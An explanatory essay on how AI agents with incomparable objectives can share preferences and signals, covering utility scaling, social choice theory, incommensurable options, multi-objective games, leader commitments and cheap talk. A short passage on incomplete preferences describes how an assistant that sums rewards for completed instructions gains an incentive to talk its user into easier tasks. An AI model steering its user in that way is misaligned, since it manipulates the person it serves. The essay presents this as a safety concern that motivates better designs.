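# How AI agents with incomparable objectives can share signals without being exploited

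## Agents, scores, and why two agents' scores cannot simply be compared

AI agents are programs that choose actions on behalf of a person or an organisation. More and more of them deal with agents that work for someone else, because the two share a computing cluster or a power line, or because one buys what the other sells. Such agents can usually do better by telling each other some of what they prefer or know, but the recipient can use the information against the sender, and the sender can distort its report in its own favour. Much of the theory comes from economists and philosophers, who studied versions of this problem among people long before AI agents existed.

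The first difficulty is that the agents' objectives often have no common unit, so nobody can say whether one agent's gain outweighs another's loss. If a scheduler counts seconds and a controller counts kilowatt-hours, anyone can add the two numbers, but the total may not mean anything.

In this theory, an agent is any system that chooses actions to do well by an objective, which is a rule for telling better outcomes from worse ones. A score is the number an agent assigns to an outcome under its own objective. Economists call this utility.

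### Two agents and one setting

Suppose two AI agents manage jobs on the same computing cluster. The cluster has a single power-saving setting, x, which runs from 0 (the processors work at full speed) to 1 (they work as slowly as the cluster allows). One agent is responsible for limiting delay, and its score is −x². The other is responsible for limiting energy use, and its score is −(1−x)². The agents must agree on one x. If they don't, the cluster holds up all their jobs and each agent scores −1.

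The disagreement point is the outcome if the agents reach no agreement, here a score of 1 each, where lower is better. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Every setting of x from 0 to 1 is a Pareto improvement on the disagreement point. At x = 0.5, both agents score 0.25 instead of 1. Even x = 0 qualifies, because the delay agent scores 0 and the energy agent still scores 1.

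So the agents should agree on a setting, but the Pareto test does not determine which one. A move from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the delay agent's cost from 0.25 to 0.16 and raises the energy agent's from 0.25 to 0.36, and every other move along the scale also helps one agent and hurts the other. Much of welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges which outcomes are better for a society, once had the same limitation. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) recalls that from the 1940s the "new welfare economics" used the Pareto comparison as its only basic criterion, and so could not choose between outcomes when interests conflicted.

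Adding the two agents' changes in cost doesn't show whether the move to 0.4 is a good trade. The move lowers one agent's cost by 0.09 and raises the other's by 0.11, a net increase of 0.02. But this sum treats a hundredth of delay cost as equal to a hundredth of energy cost, and the example gives no basis for that.

### Where the numbers come from

The standard way to derive a utility function goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It starts from an agent's choices between gambles and builds the numbers out of them. For the delay agent it works like this:

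1. Take the best setting (x = 0) and the worst (x = 1), and give them any two numbers, the larger to the best. Say 1 and 0.
2. Take a setting in between, such as x = 0.5, and offer the agent a choice: this setting for certain, or a gamble that yields the best setting with probability p and the worst otherwise.
3. Adjust p until the agent has no preference either way. The sure setting costs it 0.25 and the gamble costs it 1−p on average, so the balance comes at p = 0.75.
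4. Write down 0.75 as the score of x = 0.5, then repeat for the other settings. The result is the function U(x) = 1 − x².

The end-point scores of 1 and 0 in the first step were arbitrary. With 100 and 40 instead, the same balance point gives x = 0.5 a score of 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 85. In general, new end points turn U into V = aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. An agent that ranks gambles by average V makes the same choices as one that ranks them by average U, because the average of aU + b is a times the average of U, plus b. Only functions of this form reproduce the agent's choices, because any V that does so must satisfy V(x) = p·V(best) + (1−p)·V(worst), where p is the probability at the balance point. Since U(x) = p, this has the form aU + b.

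An agent's choices therefore determine its score only up to a multiplier and a constant. Someone who watched the delay agent choose between any number of gambles still could not learn a or b.

The gambles reveal more than an order of preference. If the delay agent's cost were x instead of x², it would rank the settings the same way, but the balance point for x = 0.5 would be 0.5. With a cost of x², going from x = 1 to x = 0.5 is worth three times as much to this agent as going from 0.5 to 0, and that ratio stays the same under every change of a and b. But the construction never gives a ratio between one agent's gain and another's.

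### The best total depends on the units

With the costs as first written, the total is x² + (1−x)². Its slope is 2x − 2(1−x), which is zero at x = 0.5, so maximising the sum of scores selects the middle setting.

Multiplying the delay agent's cost by 4 leaves the agent's choices unchanged, but the total becomes 4x² + (1−x)². Its slope is zero where 8x = 2(1−x), so the best setting is x = 0.2. The delay agent's cost, in the original units, falls to 0.04, and the energy agent's rises to 0.64.

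Suppose instead that we multiply the energy agent's cost by 9 and leave the delay agent's unchanged. The total is then x² + 9(1−x)², and its slope is zero where 2x = 18(1−x), so the best setting is x = 0.9. At that setting, the delay agent's cost is 0.81 and the energy agent's cost, before the multiplication, is 0.01.

With multipliers a for delay and b for energy, the setting x = b/(a+b) gives the best total. Every setting strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore best for some choice of units. If the delay agent's engineers start logging delay in seconds instead of minutes, a increases sixty-fold and the best setting moves to about 0.016, almost full speed, even though neither agent's preferences have changed.

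Adding a constant to one agent's cost does not change which x gives the lowest total cost. It can change the result of another popular rule, maximin, which makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible. In the original units, maximin also selects x = 0.5, where the two costs are equal. Adding 0.5 to the delay agent's cost makes them equal at x = 0.25, so maximin selects that point instead.

The same arithmetic occurs when developers train a language model on the sum of several rewards, as they often do, such as one for accuracy and one for brevity. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that under group relative policy optimisation, a standard training method, a positive linear rescaling of the rewards can change the resulting order of preference, and it proposes a variant without this defect. A single developer can at least choose the scales for one model with several objectives, but two agents with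 different owners have no single developer to choose theirs.

### How much comparison a rule needs

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many individuals' preferences into one ranking, has an exact vocabulary for this. The idea, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1970, is to state which rescalings of the scores lose no information, and then to require that a rule give the same verdict before and after any of them. A comparison between agents is meaningful only if it survives all the permitted rescalings. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the possibilities, of which these matter most here:

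| What the scores carry | Rescalings that lose nothing | A statement that now has meaning | A rule it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | Any order-preserving stretch, different for each agent | "This agent prefers A to B" | Pareto test |
| Cardinal, no comparison | Each agent has its own multiplier and constant | "For this agent, A over B matters three times as much as B over C" | Pareto test |
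| Comparable units | One multiplier for all, a separate constant for each | "This agent gains more than that one loses" | Largest sum |
| Comparable levels | One order-preserving stretch, the same for all | "This agent is worse off than that one" | Maximin |
| Full comparability | One multiplier and one constant for all | Both of the statements above | Largest sum or maximin |

The kinds of comparability between agents' scores are only partly ordered, although people call them a ladder. We can know which agent is worse off without knowing how large anyone's gains are, and vice versa. An agent's preferences over gambles can give it cardinal scores, but they don't make those scores comparable with another agent's.

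The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual preferences into a group ranking can meet five conditions together. The rule must handle every possible combination of preferences, produce a complete and consistent ranking, and place A above B when everyone does. Its ranking of A and B must depend only on how the individuals regard A and B, a condition Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, no single individual may dictate the result. Arrow considered only rules that use individuals' orderings of the options, so it was reasonable to hope that including strength of preference would make such a rule possible.

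Sen showed in 1970 that cardinal scores leave Arrow's impossibility intact if they cannot be compared across individuals. In the cluster example, suppose a rule compares x = 0.2 with x = 0.5, which the delay agent scores at −0.04 and −0.25. Multiplying both scores by a positive number and adding a constant can turn them into 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 0, or any other two numbers in the same order, and the rule must treat all of these versions alike. Strength of preference would show only against a third setting, and under the independence condition the rule cannot depend on one. The rule can therefore use only which of the agent's two scores is higher, the same information that was available in Arrow's original setting.

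A rule can meet all five demands if the agents' scores are comparable in either units or levels. If the units are comparable, the largest-sum rule meets them. If the levels are comparable, maximin does, by choosing the option that leaves the worst-off agent best off. Maximin needs only an ordering of who is worse off than whom.

Group decisions are possible without comparisons between individuals if the decision rule gives up independence. Several theorists in the 1970s concluded that they were impossible, but most specialists no longer do, for reasons Baccelli (2022) explains in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*. For example, a rule can rescale each agent's scores to run from 0 to 1 and then add them, without assuming that the original scores are comparable. Baccelli thinks such rules reintroduce comparison, because they weigh where an option lies within one agent's range against where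 it lies within another's. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, still considered richer information about well-being the most promising solution. The two agents on the cluster seem to lose little by giving up independence, since they have one fixed range of settings to consider. However, the rescaling rules and bargaining solutions that give it up have other problems, including misreporting.

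### Impossible, or only hard?

An obvious objection is that we compare different people's gains and losses every day. A nurse decides which patient's pain needs attention first, and nobody calls that decision meaningless. Perhaps a common unit exists and we just don't know it well.

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins, influenced by logical positivism, argued that comparisons of utility between people had no scientific basis: "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Arrow adopted the consensus that followed. Sen's lecture raises two objections to it. First, he draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that people could understand much about other minds without some comparison with their own. Second, he points out that comparison can be partial. Hardly anyone hesitates to say that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together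 lost, and they can say so without an exact rate for converting Nero's utility into another Roman's.

Partial comparison can rule out some settings even when the exact rate between two agents' scores is unknown. Suppose everyone accepts that a unit of delay cost on the cluster counts for somewhere between half and twice as much as a unit of energy cost. The setting with the best total then lies between x = 1/3 and x = 2/3. Settings such as 0.2 and 0.9 are excluded because moving towards the middle improves the total at every rate in the accepted range. The range does not determine which setting between 1/3 and 2/3 is best.

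People disagree about whether utilities can be compared partly because "utility" has two meanings. It can mean something like pleasure or relief from pain, in which case there is a fact about whose is greater, and evidence can reduce our ignorance of it. It can also mean the function built from an agent's preferences among gambles. Those preferences don't determine the multiplier needed to compare one agent's utility with another's, so there is no hidden fact for better measurement to find.

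A sceptic about comparison has to show that a given agent's score is only a summary of its choices, which is doubtful for human beings. A defender of comparison must name the quantity to compare, show how each score relates to it, and give a reason to weigh agents by that quantity. Sen asks "interpersonal comparison of what?" and warns that satisfied desire can mislead as a measure, because people in long deprivation may train themselves to want little and would then be counted as doing fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the opposite case, of a person whom only caviar will satisfy. If everyone's best outcome counts as equal, this person's caviar counts for as much as a modest eater's cheap meal.

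A shared physical unit is not enough to make two agents' scores comparable. Households with solar panels sometimes have to limit the power they send to the grid, and engineers look for fair ways to divide these limits among them. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) assumes that exporting two extra kilowatts is better than exporting one for any given household, but not that a kilowatt brings the same benefit to different households. According to the paper, full comparability is hard to justify without detailed calibration of how much each customer benefits from energy.

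In 1957, the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained that there is no "outside thing" against which to measure two people's utilities. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) proposes a common unit based on preferences alone. It defines the "outside thing" as a family of changes to the world, one for each amount t, where the change of size t raises every individual's score by exactly t from any starting point. Money can play this role when the value each person places on an extra coin doesn't depend on how many they already have.

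The setting x cannot serve as a common unit for the two scores, because any change in x that raises one agent's score lowers the other's. But suppose both agents also collect computing credits, and the delay agent will always give up 4 credits to avoid one unit of its cost, while the energy agent will always give up 1. If scores are measured in credits, giving each agent t credits raises both scores by t. The total cost in credits is 4x² + (1−x)², which is lowest at x = 0.2.

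A different transfer changes the result. One could instead define the unit as a package that gives the delay agent one credit and the energy agent a ninth of a credit. This passes the formal test equally well, since it only makes the energy agent's score nine times larger. The total is now 4x² + 9(1−x)², and the best setting is about 0.69. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that where several common units exist, the sums they produce will usually rank outcomes differently, and that one has to choose among them on outside economic or moral grounds. They also don't claim that their units measure what anyone feels. Their result refutes the blanket statement that preferences can never support a common unit, but it leaves the choice of unit to someone's judgement, roughly as the sceptics predicted.

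### When the agents are machines

Robbins's argument fails for many artificial agents because engineers can inspect how they work, for example by reading the delay agent's reward function line by line. But the function doesn't provide a common unit for comparing the agent's scores with another agent's. It is written as x², and writing it as 4x² would not change what the agent prefers. The claim of incomparability is therefore stronger for agents with assigned rewards than for people, since even full knowledge of both agents does not determine an exchange rate between their scores.

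The practical consequences depend on who owns the agents. A company that runs both can decide that a minute of delay is worth three kilowatt-hours and write that rate into the code. This is a business decision, which the company can make without settling the philosophical dispute. If the agents have different owners, neither owner has the authority to set the rate, and deciding whose loss is greater again involves the difficulties of comparing losses between people.

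The scale of a reward may carry no meaning, but it affects how agents learn, and methods for getting them to cooperate can fail when it changes. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In LIO, an earlier method, each agent learns how much to reward the other for its actions. Pairs trained with LIO cooperated well under the original payoffs. Rescaling the payoffs uniformly left the dilemma unchanged but degraded cooperation, because the size of the learned incentives depends on the absolute size of the rewards.

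The paper's own method, DRIVE, kept working. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbour. The neighbour subtracts that figure from its own average reward and returns the difference, and both agents adjust their rewards by it, so that an exploiter loses and its victim gains. The difference is zero between equal cooperators. However, the analysis of changing rewards applies one shared rescaling to all agents, and the subtraction makes sense only if the agents share a scale. Suppose two agents cooperate and each gets a reward of −1, but the first records its reward in a unit ten times as large, as −0.1. If both send their figures, DRIVE's formula takes 1.8 from the first agent and gives 1.8 to the second, only because their units differ.

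An outsider who sees only the numbers may be unable to tell such a case from real exploitation. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) finds the same problem in the standard theory, which cannot distinguish a change in someone's well-being from a change in the scale that represents it. When the delay agent's reported loss goes from x² to 4x², its users may have become four times as impatient, or an engineer may have switched units. The owner may also have raised the number deliberately, because doing so moves the shared setting from 0.5 to 0.2.

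## When an agent cannot rank its own options

In the cluster example, each agent had one objective and could rank every setting by it. Suppose instead that the owner asks one agent to limit both delay and energy use, but the agent has no exchange rate between them. It may prefer neither x = 0.4 nor x = 0.6, yet not regard them as equally good. Philosophers call two such options incommensurable.

Standard decision theory rules out incommensurable options because its completeness axiom says that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or values them equally. The construction of utility from gambles relied on this axiom when it scored each option by the single probability at which the agent had no preference between the option and the gamble. An agent with incommensurable options may have no preference across a range of probabilities, so the construction doesn't give the option a single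 score.

### The small-improvement test

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) uses the classic example of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home to look after his elderly mother. He had good estimates of what he could contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him, but still found neither option better.

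Perhaps he simply held the two options equal. The small-improvement test checks this:

1. Improve one option slightly. Say the student learns that he could contribute a little more to the fight than he had thought. He prefers this improved version of joining to the original.
2. If joining and staying had been equal, he would now have to prefer the improved version of joining to staying, just as someone with no preference between two ten-euro notes prefers either note plus a cent to the other.
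3. He still has no preference, so the options were not equal.

The test rules out indifference but not ignorance. Someone choosing between two sealed boxes of money, without knowing which holds more, won't be swayed by an extra cent in one of them either. Wang replies that opening the boxes would settle that choice, but perfect forecasts would not settle the student's, because his difficulty is how to weigh the war against his mother. A minority of philosophers, the epistemicists, think that even this difficulty is only ignorance, because there is a correct weighting that the student doesn't know. Wang disagrees but doesn't argue the point. The test can't settle it, because a student who didn't know the correct weighting would answer the same way.

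The philosopher Ruth Chang describes many hard choices as cases of parity, a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. As Wang explains Chang's view, two options are on a par when the values behind them are in the same neighbourhood but have no precise exchange rate, and picking arbitrarily between such options is never quite right. Wang counts more cases as incommensurable than Chang counts as parity, and sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Their disagreement bears on whether an AI agent that cannot rank its options may choose at random or should ask its owner.

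Incommensurability is also different from Pareto optimality. A shopper chooses between a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and one of 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither bundle is a Pareto improvement on the other, whether the shopper prefers one, values them equally or cannot rank them. Wang's most extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which nobody finds hard even though each option is better by some objective.

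### Why an optimiser cannot find a choice hard

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot recognise incommensurable options, for the following reasons:

1. An AI agent chooses by optimising. Given the options and the objectives, it outputs the best result.
2. There are two basic ways to optimise for several objectives. The agent can multiply each objective's score by a weight and add up the results, or it can compute the Pareto front, which is the set of options that nothing else improves on without a sacrifice somewhere.
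3. A weighted sum gives each option one number. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the agent always finds a preference or a tie.
4. A Pareto front can contain pairs that the owner clearly ranks, pairs that the owner holds equal and pairs that are incommensurable, and the front does not show which are which.
5. No later step in the usual procedure recovers the distinction. Designers either apply weights to the options on the front or leave the choice to people.

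The planning software of a self-driving car, for example, minimises one weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody claims the result is a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk. In another example, researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States, discarded those that were worse on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to the policy community.

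An agent may give two actions a probability of 50% each because the choice between them is hard, because they are equally good, or because it knows little about them. Measuring how undecided the agent is therefore doesn't distinguish these cases.

The point about weighted sums is simple arithmetic. The claim that AI agents choose by optimising is more doubtful, because many current agents run on large language models, which can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang excludes these models, and so a large share of the agents now in use, arguing that they predict text in the role of a decision-maker and do not weigh real options. Wang adds that even if language models do count as decision-makers, no study has shown them telling incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones.

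A language model is unlikely to learn the difference from human choices because of how developers collect preference data. They usually show people two answers and ask which is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people generally cannot answer that the two are incomparable. Forced choices can also make a fully rational person look only partly rational. Someone who picks A over B, and later picks B over a slightly improved version of A, appears to have made a mistake, but may have had no preference either time.

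### An agent with a set of exchange rates

Wang's argument concerns agents that use one weighted sum or a Pareto front, but Wang also suggests another design. It is based on the work of the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who explain incommensurability as a conflict between several permissible rankings. The agent holds several reward functions with slightly different weights. It prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree, treats them as equal only if every function scores them the same, and faces a hard choice when the functions conflict.

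Wang does not test the idea, but it is easy to try on the cluster. Suppose the owner accepts the same range of exchange rates as before, with delay counting for between half and twice as much as energy. The agent computes the total cost at both ends of this range:

| Setting x | Total cost if delay counts double | Total cost if delay counts half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.815 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
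| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.34 |

The agent prefers 0.4 to 0.1, because the total is lower at both rates. It has no preference between 0.4 and 0.6, because each has the lower total at one of the rates. Cutting the energy cost at 0.4 by 0.01 would not change that, so the pair passes the small-improvement test. The cut would have to exceed 0.10 before the agent preferred 0.4 to 0.6. A Pareto front would show none of this, since it contains every setting from 0 to 1.

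Both of the usual methods are extreme cases of this one. If the set contains a single exchange rate, the agent ranks its options by an ordinary weighted sum and has no hard choices. If the set contains every possible rate, the agent prefers only Pareto improvements, and nearly all its choices are hard. Between these extremes, its preferences depend on which rates the owner will accept.

An agent that cannot rank all its options can still act. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) cites Sen's point that an agent can maximise without a complete ranking by choosing an option not known to be worse than another. On the cluster, the range of rates left the settings from 1/3 to 2/3 open. All of these settings meet Sen's standard, and any two of them are incommensurable.

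Economists and computer scientists have long studied incomplete preferences. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2018) reviews why and how to model preferences this way. *The shape of incomplete preferences* represents an agent's preferences over uncertain prospects by a set of pairs, each containing a probability distribution and a utility function, so a prospect has a lower and an upper expected utility instead of one value. It reports that deleting the completeness axiom from the standard list is not enough to get this result, because another axiom is too weak without completeness and must be strengthened.

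Using a set of exchange rates doesn't refute the epistemicist view that there is one correct rate. An engineer who held that view, but knew only that the rate lay between a half and two, could write the same program. Wang distinguishes the cases by whether the set represents the designer's lack of information or the absence of a correct rate. The program's output is the same either way, so the agent needs to be told whether to gather more data when it meets a conflict.

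*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) gives two reasons for building agents with incomplete preferences. The first is fidelity to the user. An assistant with a complete ranking may steer a person towards one of two careers even if the person has not yet formed a preference between them. The second is safety. An assistant that is rewarded for carrying out whatever instruction it has, and that adds up these rewards over time, has an incentive to talk its user into giving easier instructions. Building on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, the paper proposes an assistant with complete preferences among the outcomes of any given series of instructions but no preference between different series. It would do each task well but have no reliable tendency to influence which task came next. The paper acknowledges that it remains unclear how to engineer this at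 scale.

### What such an agent can truthfully signal

Suppose another agent asks the cluster agent whether it prefers 0.4 or 0.6, and accepts only "0.4", "0.6" or "equal" as an answer. All three answers would be false. If the agent answers "equal", its partner will expect a tiny discount to create a preference, but the agent will still have none after a discount of 0.05. If the agent picks 0.6 just to have an answer, its partner will record a preference that doesn't exist. Wang describes the same problem for anyone who learns from choices. A person who goes to Lisbon may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after further thought, and the choice looks the same in each case.

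The partner therefore needs to allow a fourth answer, "no preference, and not equal". The agent can add how large a discount would give it a preference, or report its two exchange rates, from which the partner can work out all the agent's preferences. The rates are the most useful signal but also reveal the most. A partner that wants x = 0.4 would learn from them that a discount just over 0.10 is enough, and would have no reason to offer more.

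A safer message is the list of settings the agent would accept as they are, from 1/3 to 2/3. The partner can choose its favourite from the list, and the agent won't end up with a setting it ranks below another. If the agent had a complete ranking, most of these settings would be concessions. The list only protects the agent in a single decision. Over a series of trades, an agent with gaps in its preferences should also refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down, a rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite as protection against money pumps (sequences of trades that end in a sure loss).

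### Scoring each outcome or scoring the average

Most research on agents with several objectives assumes that each agent can rank all its options. The usual model is a game in which every combination of actions gives each player a vector of payoffs, with one number per objective. Each player has a utility function that turns a vector into a single score, so any two vectors can be compared. When actions vary from one round to the next, the player must still choose whether to score each outcome and average the scores, or average the payoffs and score the result.

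*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a commuter who cares about speed and comfort and multiplies the two. One day's trip has the payoffs (0, 2) and the next day's has (2, 0). Each trip scores 0, so the average score is 0. If the commuter averages the payoffs first, the result is (1, 1), which scores 1. Scoring each trip first is right for someone who needs every trip to be good, while averaging first is right for someone who cares about how commuting goes over the year. The two methods always agree if the utility function is a weighted sum.

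The order of these steps affects whether the game has a stable outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved that every finite game with single-number payoffs has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may choose their actions at random. If players score each outcome, they can replace every vector with its score, and Nash's theorem applies to the resulting game.

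*A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) showed that the guarantee fails if players score their average payoffs. In one of its games, two players each choose left or right and receive the same pair of payoffs: (4, 0) if both choose left, (0, 4) if both choose right, and (2, 2) otherwise. Player 1 adds the squares of the two numbers and so prefers lopsided results, while Player 2 multiplies the numbers and so prefers balanced ones.

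Let p be the probability that player 1 chooses left, and q the probability that player 2 does. The average payoff is (2p + 2q, 4 − 2p − 2q), which depends only on p + q. When p + q = 1, the average is (2, 2), which gives player 2 its highest possible score, 4, and player 1 its lowest, 8. Player 1 can then raise its score by switching to always left or always right. At any other average, player 2 can always raise its score by choosing q = 1 − p, so no pair of strategies is stable. If the players scored each outcome instead of the average payoff, there would be an equilibrium in which both toss a fair coin.

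The problem is that randomising can lower player 1's utility, while Nash's proof depends on players being willing to randomise. The payoffs (4, 0) and (0, 4) each score 16 for player 1, but their average scores only 8. Ropke and colleagues proved that an equilibrium must exist if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. Quasiconcave means that the average of two vectors never scores below the lower-scoring of the two. They also gave a two-action game in which both players use the sum of squares and no equilibrium exists.

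A shared signal can sometimes restore stability. Suppose a trusted device privately recommends an action to each player. If no player gains by departing from its recommendation, the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium. Rădulescu and colleagues found that such equilibria can exist in games that have no Nash equilibrium, if each recommendation stays fixed for the whole period over which a player averages its payoffs. They compare this fixed recommendation to an electricity price that holds for an hour while appliances decide every ten minutes whether to run.

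Their definition allows a player to switch to another action but not to mix actions during the period. This restriction matters in the left-right game, where they show that recommending all four combinations equally often is an equilibrium. A player 2 that follows the advice "left" averages (3, 1) and scores 3, but it would average (2, 2) and score 4 if it alternated between left and right. If the device issues a new recommendation in every round and players average over all rounds, the equilibrium can disappear even under the original definition.

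### Leaders that announce what they will do

Agents can also coordinate by having one commit publicly before the other acts. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower responds. Unlike a non-binding message, a commitment fixes what the leader will do. It can raise the leader's payoff substantially, but only if the follower can observe it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through a game in which the leader has one action that is best for it whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the leader earns 2. If it commits to playing that action only half the time, the follower becomes indifferent between its options. The leader then earns 3.5, assuming the follower switches to the option the leader prefers.

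Before agents based on language models became common, Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, tested commitments between small learning programs that score their average payoffs. Two agents played the same game thousands of times and swapped the roles of leader and follower every round. The study compared four protocols with a baseline in which the agents did not communicate:

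| Protocol | What the leader does | What the follower does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative action | Announces its next action | Adjusts its policy to the announcement, then acts | Faster learning, less straying from compromises |
| Self-interested action | Announces the action it prefers to lead with | Uses a separate response for each announcement | Agents cycle between different joint actions |
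| Cooperative policy | Announces the probabilities of all its actions | Adjusts its policy to them, then acts | Much the same as cooperative action, with less precise coordination |
| Hierarchical | Learns whether to announce anything | Follows whichever procedure the leader chose | Communication emerges, and cycles appear in some runs |

The cooperative protocols defend against exploitation by requiring each agent to use the same policy as leader and as follower. If an agent changes its policy to take advantage of an announcement, it must lead with the changed policy in the next round, when its partner can respond in kind. This works only because the experimenters imposed the rule on both agents. Agents with different owners would need some way to check that the other side was following it.

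The five games used the two utility functions from the left-right game, so one agent preferred lopsided payoffs and the other balanced ones. Two of the games had no Nash equilibrium, one had a single equilibrium, and two had several. The researchers ran each experiment for 5,000 rounds and repeated it 100 times.

Agents that did not communicate mostly found an equilibrium in the games that had one. In the two games that had none, their strategies kept cycling, but their scores, averaged over the runs, stabilized. Cooperative announcements sped up learning in the games with equilibria. In the other two, the announcements kept the agents closer to the compromises they would have reached anyway.

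In one game, self-interested agents alternated between two equilibria, with payoff vectors (4, 1) and (3, 2). The first equilibrium gives the agents scores of 17 and 4, and the second gives them 13 and 6, so each agent prefers a different one. The leading agent announced its part of the equilibrium it preferred, and the other went along. When each agent leads once, the average payoff over the two rounds is (3.5, 1.5), which gives scores of 14.5 and 5.25, a compromise between the two equilibria.

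Ropke and colleagues call such a pattern a cyclic Nash equilibrium, a repeating sequence of strategies that neither agent gains by leaving. Their clearest example is a game in which both agents receive (10, 2) if both choose A, (2, 10) if both choose B, and (0, 0) if they choose differently. Each agent's score is the product of its two average payoffs. If they always choose A or always choose B, each scores 10 × 2 = 20. If they alternate together between A and B, the average payoff is (6, 6) and each scores 36. If one agent leaves the cycle, both receive (0, 0) in every round where their choices differ.

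The agents need to coordinate to reach 36. If each tossed its own coin, they would choose differently half the time, average (3, 3) and score only 9. An announcement before each round prevents this. Alternating helps only because the agents score the average. If they scored each outcome separately, alternating would get them 20, the same as always choosing A. The example involves no conflict because the two agents want exactly the same thing.

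Under the hierarchical protocol, agents can stay silent. In the games without an equilibrium, after longer training, the self-interested agent that preferred lopsided payoffs announced about 80% of the time, and the one that preferred balanced payoffs about 20%. The researchers think this is probably because the agent that preferred balance could get its ideal payoff of (2, 2) without announcing, so an announcement could only put that payoff at risk. The agent that preferred lopsided payoffs gained early in training from its partner's imperfect responses to its announcements.

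In the games that had equilibria, some pairs coordinated through the choice of whether to announce, with one agent always announcing and the other never. Other pairs stuck with whatever had worked in the early rounds, even when a cycle might have served them better.

The best announcement depends on the game. An agent that announces its next move in rock-paper-scissors will lose, but announcing that it will play each move a third of the time tells its opponent nothing exploitable. When some combinations of actions are unacceptable to both sides, announcing a specific action is better because it lets them avoid those combinations. These results come from games with at most three actions per player and no randomness in the payoffs, so they show that such behaviour can emerge but not how often it would in realistic settings.

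### Learning what the follower wants

Later work on vector payoffs has moved towards agents that learn each other's preferences. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that each have their own rewards and preferences over objectives such as efficiency and risk, but also share a team reward, such as for winning a game. The team reward gives them a common interest that agents with separate owners may lack.

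*Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh, 2025) cites the earlier announcement protocols but instead has the leader offer part of its own payoff to the follower in return for a particular action. The leader knows the follower's payoffs but not how the follower weighs the objectives. The follower never reports these weights, so the leader infers them from which offers the follower accepts.

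In one of their games, the follower gives the first objective a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Without a payment, it chooses an action with payoffs of (1, 1), which it scores as 1. The leader wants it to take an action with payoffs of (0.8, 0.2), which it scores as 0.68. A payment of 0.4 in the first objective adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, raising the follower's score for that action to 1. The leader then scores 1.4, compared with at most 1 without payments.

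A leader that doesn't know the follower's weights has to experiment. An offer that is better for the follower on every objective will always be accepted but reveals nothing about the weights. An informative offer is better on one objective and worse on another, so that either answer rules out some possible weights. Srisawad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a leader that takes the long-term value of this information into account will eventually find the cheapest payment that works. In their simulations, the leader could gain from such payments in only about 30–40% of random games.

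Accepting an offer never leaves the follower worse off than staying silent, so in that sense it is not exploited. But once the leader has learned the follower's weights from its honest answers, the leader can keep the entire gain. Srisawad and colleagues point out that a follower that was also learning could reject some good offers to get better ones, or randomize its answers to hide its weights.

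## When a hint can be believed

The leader in the payment game learned the follower's weights by watching which offers it accepted. Asking would have been faster, but the follower could have given whatever answer brought it better offers. Economists call messages like this cheap talk: they cost nothing, bind no one, and nobody can check them. (Evidence that a sender can withhold but not fake belongs to a separate theory, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains.)

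*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a receiver can sometimes believe cheap talk from a sender whose objective differs from its own. In the paper's model, usually called the Crawford–Sobel model, a sender with a moderate bias can say something believable, as long as it is vague.

### A sender that wants a little more

Suppose the delay agent on the cluster knows what share ω of the processors tonight's job will need. Every value of ω from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A second agent, the allocator, doesn't know ω but decides what share a to reserve. The allocator wants to reserve exactly what the job needs, so its score is −(a−ω)². The delay agent wants a safety margin b on top, so its score is −(a−ω−b)². The delay agent sends one message, and then the allocator chooses a.

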